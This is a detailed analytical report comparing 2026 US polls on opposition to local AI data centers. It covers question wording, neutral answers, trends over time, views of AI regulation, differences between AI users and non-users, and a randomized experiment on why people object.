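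Support fell 14 points more among the oldest respondents than among the youngest, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Few other differences in movement between groups exceed sampling error. However, this comparison was picked from many, and support among the youngest started at 10%, so it could not have fallen by 16 points.

Other surveys differ on whether young adults are more opposed. In January, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of adults under 30 said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 26% of those 65 and over, and the pattern was similar for other effects. The University of Virginia survey found intense opposition among young adults and widespread opposition at other ages. But Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in total opposition in March, when Annenberg was finishing the spring interviews that showed a 17-point gap.

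Gallup's question mentioned AI, but that does not explain the discrepancy. In Annenberg's spring wave, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 32% of those 65 and over, so mentioning AI should have widened the age gap if it had any effect. Annenberg's evidence that young people are more opposed is fairly good, since the gap appeared in both waves. But most respondents were the same in both waves, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

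### A rise of about the same size everywhere

The simplest description of the group results is that opposition rose by about 12 points in every group. That rise is within the margin of error of the change measured for each party and age group in the table, including independents, even if repeat interviews narrow the margins by a quarter. The groups may well have differed, but a survey of 1,300 people is too small to detect differences unless they are large.

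The topline has no breakdown by sex, race, income, region or type of community. Levendusky, the Annenberg political scientist, told WHYY that opposition existed both in places with organized campaigns against data centers and in places without them, but the center has not published figures for this.

Polling for Heatmap, a climate news site, covers some of the missing groups. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), Heatmap's executive editor, Robinson Meyer, wrote that opinion had moved against data centers by 33 points in the year to August, with shifts across age, sex, income, party, and urban and rural areas. Among rural voters, opponents outnumbered supporters by 63 points. Gallup found that groups differed more in how strongly they opposed data centers than in whether they opposed them. In March, 55% of women were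 strongly opposed, compared with 43% of men. Total opposition was 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West.

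## What other polls find and why their numbers differ

Two national polls taken in the second week of August 2026 differed by 29 points on opposition to local data centers. Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, found that 75% of registered voters opposed a data center near where they live. The polling company Public First, working with the technology think tank ITIF, found that 46% of adults opposed one in their community. Each poll had about 2,000 respondents, so chance alone should rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Annenberg's summer figure of 61% is about halfway between the two results.

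The two polls differed in their respondents, the location they described, the answer choices they offered and the surrounding questions. Other polls help show how much some of these differences matter.

### The national polls of 2026

Gallup (2026) gives the exact question and answers from its March poll, and Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers three of its own surveys of registered voters. Rasmussen Reports describes its June poll of likely voters in *Data Centers* and its second poll, in November, in *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

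Other figures come secondhand from news outlets and analysts. Draeger (2026), in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, cites an Economist/YouGov poll, probably the one from May 29 to June 1. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) covers a Decision Desk poll conducted by SurveyMonkey but doesn't give its dates or sample size. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes CNBC's October results, and Lundry lists the exit polls from the November 3 midterms.

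The last column of the table leaves out everyone who took neither side. A dash means that the figure for support is missing.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Location | Opposed (%) | In favor (%) | Opposed among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Feb 17–Mar 20 | 1,330 adult citizens, probability panel | In your area | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Gallup | Mar 2–18 | 1,000 adults, random phone numbers | In your area | 71 | 27 | 72 |
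| Change Research | Apr 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters, online | Local area | 65 | 25–26 | 72 |
| Economist/YouGov | About Jun 1 | Adults, online | Community | 60 | 24 | 71 |
| University of Virginia | June | About 3,200 adults | Local area | 65 | About 17 | About 79 |
| Rasmussen Reports | Jun 21–23 | 1,129 likely voters, phone and online | Community | 52 | 39 | 57 |
| Annenberg | Jun 16–Jul 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, probability panel | In your area | 61 | 14 | 81 |
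| Public First with ITIF | Aug 8–12 | 2,007 adults, online | Community | 46 | 26 | 64 |
| Heatmap Pro | Aug 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters, online by text message | Near where you live | 75 | – | – |
| Decision Desk | Not given | SurveyMonkey respondents | Near home | 69 | – | – |
| CNBC | October | Voters | Within 10 miles | 63 | 13 | 83 |
| Politico | October | Adults | Within three miles | 50 | – | – |
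| NBC exit poll | Nov 3 | Midterm voters | Community | 76 | – | – |
| Rasmussen Reports | Nov 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters, phone and online | Community | 57 | 35 | 62 |

Every pollster that repeated its question found opposition rising, but the opposition column shows no clear trend from top to bottom because differences in method are large enough to hide months of real change. Gallup's 71% in March, for example, is higher than most of the summer figures.

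Roughly 17% of respondents to the University of Virginia's survey supported a local data center. This is an estimate, because it comes from subtracting the 2,642 who did not support one from a total of about 3,200.

The CBS News exit poll also found 76% opposed. CBS and NBC have shared exit poll interviews in past elections, so the matching figures may be one result reported twice. The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of the same electorate, put opposition at about three-quarters.

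### The neutral answer

Gallup and Annenberg were both interviewing in March and both asked about construction "in your area", but Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg found 49%. The most obvious difference between the polls is that Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 30% did. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and recorded "no opinion" for only 3%.

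One way to compare such polls is to look only at people who took a side:

share opposed = opposed / (opposed + in favor)

- Annenberg, spring: 49 / (49 + 21) = 70%
- Gallup, March: 71 / (71 + 27) = 72%

The gap shrinks from 22 points to 2, well within the margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. Annenberg's result would match Gallup's if, of the 30 points for "neither", about 22 moved to opposition, 6 to support and 2 to "no opinion". That division between opposition and support is close to the split among people who had already taken a side.

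Annenberg's neutral answer, "neither", probably doesn't explain the whole 22-point gap in opposition between its poll and Gallup's. A neutral answer should mostly attract people with weak views, but 17 of the 22 points come from strong opposition, which was 48% in Gallup's poll and 31% in Annenberg's. Part of the gap may come from how the questions were asked. Gallup's interviewers read theirs aloud over the phone, while most Annenberg respondents read it on a screen, and people can choose extreme answers more readily over the phone. Gallup's question also mentioned AI.

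The University of Virginia's June survey copied Gallup's question almost word for word but included "no opinion" among the answers. It found 65% opposed, compared with Gallup's 71%. Among people who took a side, opposition rose from 72% in Gallup's poll to about 79%, so comparing the headline figures gives the wrong direction of change.

Many people have reason to choose a neutral answer. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that most Americans in a June poll felt they did not know a lot about data centers. Polls without a neutral answer push these people to take a side. This gives a better idea of how they might vote on a ballot measure, but it also makes tentative opinions look settled.

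In Annenberg's summer wave, 81% of those who took a side were opposed (61 out of 75), up 11 points from the spring. Opposition therefore grew more than it would have if people leaving the middle had split the same way as those who had already taken a side, and support also fell.

Without a neutral answer, opposition would have reached 81% of all Americans only if the 25% who chose "neither" leaned the same way as everyone else. None of the later polls in the table has total opposition above 76%, a level Annenberg's figure would reach if only about 60% of the "neither" group were opposed. People who were still neutral by July may therefore have been more evenly divided than those who had taken a side, though the 76% comes from midterm voters and is only a rough guide to all adults.

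### "In your area" and "near your home"

Opposition grows as the proposed site gets closer. The best evidence comes from polls that ask about several locations in the same survey, since the sample and the answer options stay the same. Change Research has done this three times:

| Opposed to building data centers (%) | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 14 | 42 | 53 |
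| In your local area | 26 | 52 | 65 |
| On property near your home | 40 | 64 | 73–74 |

In April, opposition was about 12 points higher for the local area than for the country, and another 8 or 9 points higher for property near home. Asking these questions one after another may exaggerate the difference by drawing attention to distance. But a Stockton University poll in New Jersey shows the same pattern. Lundry reports that 40% opposed data centers nationally, 52% in New Jersey, and 65% in their own town.

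The Change Research figures also show that distance cannot explain the rise. From March 2025 to April 2026, opposition to data centers in the country as a whole and in the local area rose by the same 39 points, as voters became less willing to have them anywhere.

Comparisons of distance across pollsters are much less reliable. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compared three polls in February and found less support for a data center "in their community" than "in their area", and less still for one "within 10 miles of your home". Each wording came from a different pollster, so other differences between the polls could explain the results. For many people, ten miles is also farther than the edge of their community. In October, opposition was higher at the greater distance, the reverse of the expected pattern. CNBC's poll found that 63% of voters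 opposed a data center within ten miles of home, while Politico's found that 50% of adults opposed one within three miles.

### AI and the surrounding questions

Mentioning AI seems to affect answers about local projects less than distance does. In April, Change Research tested its questions with and without a mention of AI. Opposition to building data centers nationally was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, but the figures for local construction barely differed. The mention of AI is therefore a weak explanation for gaps of 20 points or more between polls on local data centers.

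The format of the ITIF poll probably matters more. Public First asked about data centers as one of ten kinds of development, including housing, highways, shopping malls and wind farms. For each kind, between 27% and 40% of respondents took neither side. Opposition was low for almost all of them. Only 33% opposed a power plant or other electric infrastructure, which was the second most opposed item. Gallup's March poll, which had no neutral answer, put opposition to a local nuclear power plant at 53%. The comparison is loose, because a nuclear plant is more controversial than a power line, but it suggests that Public First's format produces low opposition in general.

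Data centers had the least support of the ten developments in the ITIF poll. In Gallup's poll, opposition to data centers was higher than the 63% peak Gallup has recorded for nuclear plants since it began asking about them in 2001.

These differences might explain most of the 29-point gap in August. Excluding people who took neither side raises opposition in the ITIF poll from 46% to 64%. In Change Research's April survey, opposition among people who took a side was about 9 points higher when the question asked about property near home instead of the local area. A similar change in wording might bring the ITIF result to about 73%.

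Heatmap's figure also needs to exclude people who took neither side. According to NationofChange, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. That implies a gap of about 60 points overall and support of about 15%, so about 83% of those who took a side were opposed. The list format, the use of registered voters and the way each company found its respondents could all have contributed to the remaining difference of about 10 points.

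### Adults and voters

Registered voters tend to be older and more interested in politics than other adults. This could move the result in either direction. Older people were less opposed in the Annenberg survey, but people who follow politics closely are more likely to have an opinion.

Polling registered voters instead of all adults probably has little effect on total opposition. If three-quarters of adults were registered and opposition among them were 10 points higher than among the rest, a poll of registered voters would show opposition only 2.5 points higher than a poll of all adults, because the adult sample is mostly registered voters too.

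Likely voters are a narrower group, and a pollster has to predict who they are. Support for data centers is by far the highest in Rasmussen's polls of likely voters, at 39% in June and 35% in November, even though Rasmussen's reference to "massive data centers" would normally be expected to reduce it.

Rasmussen's November poll found that 57% of likely voters opposed a data center in their community. That level is an outlier, and having too many Republicans in the sample alone does not explain it. In the CBS exit poll two weeks earlier, 62% of Republicans were opposed, so even a sample made up entirely of Republicans who voted would have shown more opposition than Rasmussen found. Rasmussen's poll is still useful for measuring change since June.

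### Random and opt-in samples

Gallup called randomly generated phone numbers, and SSRS recruited the Annenberg panel from random addresses. YouGov and SurveyMonkey rely mainly on opt-in samples, in which people volunteer by joining an online panel or responding to an advertisement or link. Weighting may only partly correct for how these volunteers differ from everyone else.

This problem also affects the margin of error, because the usual formula assumes random selection. Change Research instead gives a "modeled" margin of 2.0 points for its April poll, which is reliable only to the extent that weighting has removed the differences between its respondents and other voters.

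Three spring polls asked about data centers in the respondent's area, and the type of sample made little visible difference to the results. Among people who took a side, opposition was 70% in Annenberg's panel, 72% in Gallup's phone survey and 72% in Change Research's online survey. The agreement is encouraging, though errors in different directions could have canceled out.

Pollsters using similar methods can still differ consistently from one another, which survey researchers call a house effect. Public First conducted the ITIF poll and Politico's polls through July, all of which showed low opposition. In Politico's January poll, 37% supported a data center and 28% opposed it, so about a third took neither side. PF Global, which Politico named as the pollster for its October poll, recorded 50% opposed. That figure and Heatmap's 75% could both be right, because with so many people taking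 neither side, half of all adults can be opposed while opponents far outnumber supporters.

### How fast opposition rose

The safest way to measure change is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster, because any house effect should then be about the same each time.

Heatmap Pro asked its question four times between August 2025 and August 2026. NationofChange gives most of the results, and Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* adds the exact May figures of 71% opposed, including 55% strongly opposed. The monthly rates below use the approximate time between polls.

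| Poll | Period | Opposed at start (%) | Opposed at end (%) | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, local area | Mar 2025–Dec 2025 | 26 | 52 | 2.9 |
| Change Research, local area | Dec 2025–Apr 2026 | 52 | 65 | 3.3 |
| Heatmap Pro | Aug 2025–Feb 2026 | 42 | 51 | 1.5 |
| Heatmap Pro | Feb 2026–May 2026 | 51 | 71 | 6.7 |
| Heatmap Pro | May 2026–Aug 2026 | 71 | 75 | 1.3 |
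| Annenberg | Spring–summer 2026 | 49 | 61 | 3.0 |
| Politico | Jan 2026–Oct 2026 | 28 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Rasmussen Reports | Jun 2026–Nov 2026 | 52 | 57 | 1.0 |

All five pollsters found that opposition rose, and four found roughly the same rate of increase over their full polling periods. Opposition rose by about 3.0 points a month in Change Research's polls, 2.8 in Heatmap's, 3.0 in Annenberg's and 2.4 in Politico's. Annenberg's 12-point increase was therefore typical of a shift that had begun at least a year earlier. Because Annenberg first asked its question in February 2026, its survey missed the period when supporters outnumbered opponents.

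The polls differ on when opinion moved fastest. Heatmap's results suggest a sudden change between February and May, while Change Research's show a large shift before the end of 2025. By December, 64% of Change Research's respondents opposed a data center near their home, but in February only 51% of Heatmap's did. This gap is odd because Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's polls, is part of Change Research. One of the samples may have been unusual, or the difference between Change Research's wording, "property near your home", and Heatmap's may have affected the answers more than it seems. If Heatmap's February figure was too low, the increase that followed was smaller than 20 points.

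Two polls from November 2025 suggest that Americans were still divided. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about a data center "in your area", and Harvard University's Salata Institute described their opinion as split. Tom's Hardware reported that 47% of respondents to a survey for the real estate company Redfin opposed AI data centers in their neighborhood.

The wording of Politico's question may also have changed since January, when its trend begins. Politico says the question is about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home, but FiftyPlusOne says the January version was about the "local area". If so, greater proximity could account for part of the 22-point rise. The Change Research results suggest an effect of roughly 8 to 14 points, which would still leave a substantial increase.

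### Whether the rise continued after July

Opposition probably kept rising after Annenberg's last interviews, though most of the evidence suggests it rose more slowly. Heatmap's figure rose by only 4 points between May and August. If the May poll had the same 2.3-point margin of error as the August one, the margin for the change is about 3.3 points, so the rise was probably real. Strong opposition rose from 55% to 61%.

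YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) covers a poll from August 28 to 31. Opposition in that poll was at most 6 or 7 points higher than the 60% in late spring, three months earlier. YouGov also asked whether new data centers were good or bad for the country, and 51% said bad while 20% said good, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 26 points in the May 29 to June 1 poll, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026).

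Rasmussen provides the latest comparison. Its reported margin of 3 points for each poll implies a margin of about 4.2 points for the change, so the 5-point rise from June to November is barely statistically significant. The rise in strong opposition from 35% to 38% could easily be chance. Rasmussen calls the first poll its July poll because it published the result on July 2, but it conducted the interviews from June 21 to 23, so some of the rise may have happened before the end of July.

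Politico's results show less sign of slowing. According to the Washington Examiner, opposition in July was 53% among Harris voters and 33% among Trump voters. If nonvoters were in between, the national figure was probably around 43%. The rise to 50% in October would then be about 7 points in three months, nearly the same pace as in the first half of the year. That estimate depends heavily on nonvoters' views.

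Opposition tends to grow more slowly once most people are opposed, because fewer are left to change their minds, but Heatmap's figures suggest that this was not the only reason for the slowdown. In February, 49% of voters were not yet opposed, and by May opposition had grown by 20 points, a net gain equal to 41% of that group. In May, 29% were not yet opposed, and by August opposition had grown by 4 points, a net gain of 14%. If the February figure was too low, the true slowdown was milder. Even so, 14% is well below the gain of nearly a quarter in Annenberg's survey between the spring and summer, although the Annenberg period was a month longer.

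## What did not change: views of AI and its regulation

While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, answers to two broad questions about AI barely changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The table gives the results for both questions, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

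| Answer | Spring (%) | Summer (%) | Change, separate samples (points) | Change, same people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact will be negative | 41.9 | 39.5 | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Government has done too little | 65.4 | 67.9 | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much | 8.2 | 8.3 | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

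Views of AI did not harden the way opposition to data centers did. The share of respondents expecting AI to have a positive impact went from 17% to 18%, and the share expecting a very negative impact went from 22% to 21%.

### What "held steady" means

The center said in its August release that these views had "held steady", which means only that the survey detected no change. All the intervals in the table include zero, but most also include shifts of several points. A comparison of two samples this size would detect a true 5-point change in the share expecting harm only about half the time, and a 7-point change about four times in five.

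The regulation result is the less certain of the two. Among people interviewed twice, the share saying there is "too little" regulation rose by 3.4 points, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 7 times in 100. Demand for regulation may well have grown slightly. The summer survey also covered gloomier subjects just before the regulation question, which could also have contributed to the rise. The question about AI's impact on the country came before those subjects, so they would not have affected its answers.

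The change in opposition to data centers was 14 points higher than the change in expected harm and 9 points higher than the change in demand for regulation. Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points if the changes are treated as independent, so both gaps are statistically significant. This direct comparison is needed because a significant change on one question and a nonsignificant change on another do not prove that the two changes differ.

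Pew's polling also suggests that general opinion of AI was flat. In a survey from June 22 to 28, during Annenberg's summer wave, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 50% a year earlier. Its last big increase was from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Opinion of AI had therefore worsened about two years before other pollsters began recording a rise in opposition to data centers in 2025.

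People's expectations about particular effects of AI can worsen even when their overall view of it is stable. In the same Pew survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

General views may also have moved after Annenberg's interviews ended. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll from September 18 to 21. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that favorable views rose from 42% in September to 46% in early October, while unfavorable views fell from 51% to 45%. Some of that change could be sampling error.

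How negative Americans appear about AI depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares Annenberg's result with four other surveys based on random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the ratio varied widely, from about two to one in Annenberg's survey to more than five to one in Pew's. In Quinnipiac's survey, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Pew's February question about AI's impact on society over 20 years is the closest match to Annenberg's. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact, close to Annenberg's 42% that spring.

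### What people want from regulation

Majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little. Among Democrats, the share went from 77% to 80%, and among Republicans from 53% to 58%. Neither rise is statistically significant.

People who were pessimistic about AI were the most likely to want more regulation, but many optimists wanted it too. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. In the same survey wave, about half (52%) said the federal government should take the lead on regulation, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure.

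Annenberg's question did not name a specific rule, so someone who answered "too little" could have been thinking of chatbots for children, job losses or data centers. Later polls were more specific. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. However, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

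### Thirteen areas of benefit and harm

Annenberg also asked what impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The net figure below is the percentage expecting a positive impact minus the percentage expecting a negative one, calculated before rounding. The remaining respondents expected an equal mix of both.

| Area | Wave | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Not sure (%) | Net (points) |
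|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | Spring | 57 | 16 | 10 | +41 |
| Government effectiveness | Spring | 24 | 31 | 17 | −7 |
| The economy | Spring | 19 | 38 | 17 | −19 |
| Creative arts | Spring | 22 | 43 | 10 | −21 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 14 | 38 | 26 | −24 |
| Mental health and well-being | Spring | 17 | 48 | 14 | −31 |
| U.S.–China relations | Spring | 5 | 43 | 30 | −38 |
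| Education and skill development | Summer | 29 | 40 | 7 | −11 |
| Environmental protection | Summer | 15 | 48 | 15 | −33 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | Summer | 12 | 51 | 9 | −39 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 12 | 58 | 7 | −46 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 11 | 61 | 12 | −50 |
| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 6 | 69 | 8 | −63 |

No area appeared in both waves, so the table can't show trends. It also isn't a single ranking, as the center warns in its topline. People judged medical research alongside the economy and the arts, and privacy alongside jobs and children's safety, and the neighboring items may have affected their answers. Each net figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points. The gap between privacy and children's safety, both from the summer, is too large to be chance, but the 1-point difference between online news and relations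 with China is within the margin of error.

Utility costs and the environment are the two areas most obviously connected to data centers, but Annenberg asked about utility costs only in the spring and about the environment only in the summer. The survey therefore cannot show whether worry about either one grew along with opposition to the centers.

The August documents label one of the spring items "U.S. competition with China", but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's May topline listed the same item, with the same results, as "Relations between the United States and China". The May release also referred to relations, so respondents probably saw that wording. Someone who expects AI to damage relations may be worried about hostility between the two countries, while someone who expects it to damage American competition with China presumably thinks the United States will fall behind. The 43%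 negative result is therefore not evidence that Americans expect to lose an AI race. The August documents also shortened the labels for several other items. For example, they dropped "such as electricity or water" from utility costs, which changes the meaning much less.

According to the August release, the areas closest to people's own lives drew the most negative answers. Privacy, children's safety and jobs fit that pattern. Household utility costs, at −24, don't, and neither do relations with China, which are about as distant from daily life as anything on the list. On jobs, people were also more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. In the spring, 41% of employed respondents were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, while in the summer 58% of all respondents expected AI to be bad for employment.

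Even the optimism about medical research has limits. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found people split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' health. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI handling tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable.

### AI users and non-users

The center divided respondents by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Non-users had never done so, light users had done so between once and "a few times", and heavy users "many times" or "almost every day". These are the summer results:

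| Answer | Non-users (%) | Light users (%) | Heavy users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| AI's impact on the country will be positive | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| AI will harm education | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| AI will harm jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| AI will harm privacy | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64 | 60 | 60 |
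| Strongly oppose them | 51 | 44 | 41 |

The share who expected AI to harm the country was 25 points lower among heavy users than among non-users, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Levendusky called frequent users the most optimistic about AI. They were more optimistic than the other groups, but they were evenly divided between expecting good and harm.

Opposition to data centers was nearly the same in all three groups. The 4-point difference between non-users and heavy users has the same margin of error of about 9 points, so a moderate difference could still exist. Strong opposition was 10 points higher among non-users, which is at the edge of statistical significance. These results suggest that using AI is at most weakly related to opposing data centers.

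The gap in expected harm between heavy AI users and non-users remained after the Annenberg Public Policy Center accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. It is therefore unlikely that the gap exists only because, say, college graduates use AI more. When the center considered both how much people had heard about AI and how much they used it, only use predicted a less negative outlook. The release does not give the size of the gap after these adjustments.

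In another test, which used the repeat interviews, people's AI use in the spring did not predict their opposition to data centers in the summer. The timing helps because someone's opinion in July cannot have affected what they said about their AI use in March. The release does not describe a similar test of whether spring use predicted a later rise in optimism about AI.

None of this shows that using AI makes people optimistic, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults who don't use chatbots why, six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 60% of people more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited.

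A third factor, such as occupation, could also drive both use and optimism. A programmer may use AI daily because an employer provides it and feel hopeful because the industry is doing well, and the center does not list occupation among its controls. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found a steeper pattern in November 2025, when 66% of daily users and 19% of people who never used AI expected it to make society better. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. This is plausible, but its survey did not follow the same people over time either.

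In Annenberg's summer wave, 37% of adults under 30 were heavy AI users, compared with 21% of people 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of the older group. Whatever makes young people pessimistic evidently outweighs what makes frequent users more hopeful.

Using AI could make people more optimistic about it even though the country did not become more optimistic as use spread. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose from 22% in February 2024 to 36% in February 2026, while concern stayed flat. Even if the whole 25-point gap in Annenberg's survey were an effect of use, moving another 14% of adults from no use to heavy use would lower expected harm by only 3 or 4 points, which bad news about AI could easily cancel out.

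### The fall in reported AI use

The release says AI use "remain[s] widespread" but does not mention that reported use fell. The share using AI almost every day dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The share who had used it at least a few times fell from 67% to 59%. Each change exceeds its margin of error of 4 to 5 points, even when the waves are treated as separate samples.

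Most respondents were the same people in both surveys, so a change in who responded is an unlikely cause. The question's wording was identical in both toplines, and it came second in the AI series, before any of the questions that changed.

Other surveys make a lasting national decline hard to believe. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reported that the share of adults who had used an AI platform in the past week rose from 52% in February to 65% in May, based on separate polls of about 1,000 adults each. SSRS also conducts Annenberg's interviews, so the disagreement can't be explained simply by the use of different polling companies.

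Daily use of AI at work also rose slightly, from 13% of employees in February (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*) to 15% in the second quarter (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

Near-daily use may have dipped for the summer, since students and teachers were on vacation for much of the June and July interviews, and the SSRS comparison ended in May. Use fell most among adults under 30, from 25% to 14%. It also fell from 17% to 11% among people 65 and over, few of whom are in school, but that group is small enough that the drop could be due to chance.

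People may also have changed their minds about what counts as AI. The question asked how often they "use or interact with" it, which could include the summaries above search results, a smart speaker or only a chatbot. Other polls show how much this matters:

- In February, 24% of adults used chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). That is close to Annenberg's 22%, but the similarity is misleading. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 7% among people 65 and over, while 17% of them told Annenberg they used AI almost every day.
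- In March, Ipsos (2026) found that half of adults had used an AI service in the past week. Only 16% of those users had done so on six or seven days, according to the Ipsos (2026) topline, which works out to about 8% of all adults.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that small changes to its questions, such as replacing "past week" with "past 7 days", may affect the answers. Annenberg kept its wording the same, but a respondent who counted search summaries as AI use in March and counted only chatbots in July would have reported less use without changing any habits.

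Being interviewed a second time might also have lowered reported AI use. Annenberg's respondents may have overstated their use in the spring and answered more honestly in the summer, as the frequently surveyed panelists in Pew's experiment perhaps did. The center has published nothing that can distinguish this explanation from a summer drop in use or a narrower idea of what counts as AI.

The fall in use had almost no effect on the data center result. In the spring, opposition was 53% among non-users and 48% among both light and heavy users. At those rates, moving 5% of adults into the non-user group would raise total opposition by about a quarter of a percentage point.

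It matters more for comparisons between users and non-users. In the spring, 46% of non-users, 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users expected harm, so the steady decline with use appeared only in the summer. The gap between non-users and heavy users grew from 12 points to 25. Some of that growth may be chance, since its margin of error is about 14 points. Some may also come from people changing groups. If the less enthusiastic heavy users reported using AI less in July, the remaining heavy users would look more optimistic even if nobody's opinion had changed.

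## Whether people object to the building or to AI

Researchers disagree about what opponents of data centers object to. The Annenberg Public Policy Center stresses concrete local worries, because opposition rose while views of AI did not, and people who use AI heavily were about as opposed as people who never use it. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a randomized experiment. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weigh the pros and cons of a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, thinks people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

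Whether people object to the building or to AI affects what could change their minds. A developer can install quieter cooling or pay for a new power line, but neither would satisfy someone who objects to AI.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Levendusky's examples of concrete worries were privacy, jobs and a nearby data center, and the first two are complaints about AI.

### The Virginia experiment

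The institute recruited 809 American adults and randomly assigned each of them to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, describes the sample as politically representative. An even split would put about 200 people in each group. Nobody saw more than one facility, so nobody was ranking a data center against a landfill. Respondents reported:

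- how they would feel about the facility being built within 10 miles of their home
- how much it would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country
- how opportunistic the company behind it seemed, such as whether it would break promises or hurt the community to get ahead
- whatever thoughts they had while considering it, in their own words

People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they preferred a nuclear plant to a data center. They expected data centers to bring the smallest local benefits of the four facilities. They rated data center developers the most opportunistic and warehouse developers the least.

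The gap between warehouses and data centers is clearest in the written answers. Of the people who considered a warehouse, 33% mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered a data center mentioned them, and a fifth of those mentions were skeptical. With 200 people in each group, the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

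Cole gives the other main results as rankings. In groups of this size, the shares opposing two facilities would have to differ by about 10 points to rule out chance with much confidence. The preference for nuclear plants over data centers is still credible because Gallup found an 18-point gap in the same direction in March.

The experiment's support for a conclusion about AI is less clear. Random assignment shows that people respond differently to a data center than to a warehouse, but the two differ in many ways, including power use, jobs, noise and familiarity. No group considered a data center unrelated to AI, so the conclusion depends on the researchers' interpretation of the other answers.

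Some of those answers fit the local explanation better. Warehouses were the most popular of the four facilities, apparently because people expected jobs from them, even though warehouses call Amazon to mind. An association with a big technology company therefore does not seem to be enough to turn people against a building. Respondents also thought data centers would benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would, which would be surprising if they were condemning the industry. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance, from low for the town to highest for the nation. Cole calls this a key pattern behind ordinary "not in my backyard" opposition, in which people refuse to bear local costs for benefits that go elsewhere.

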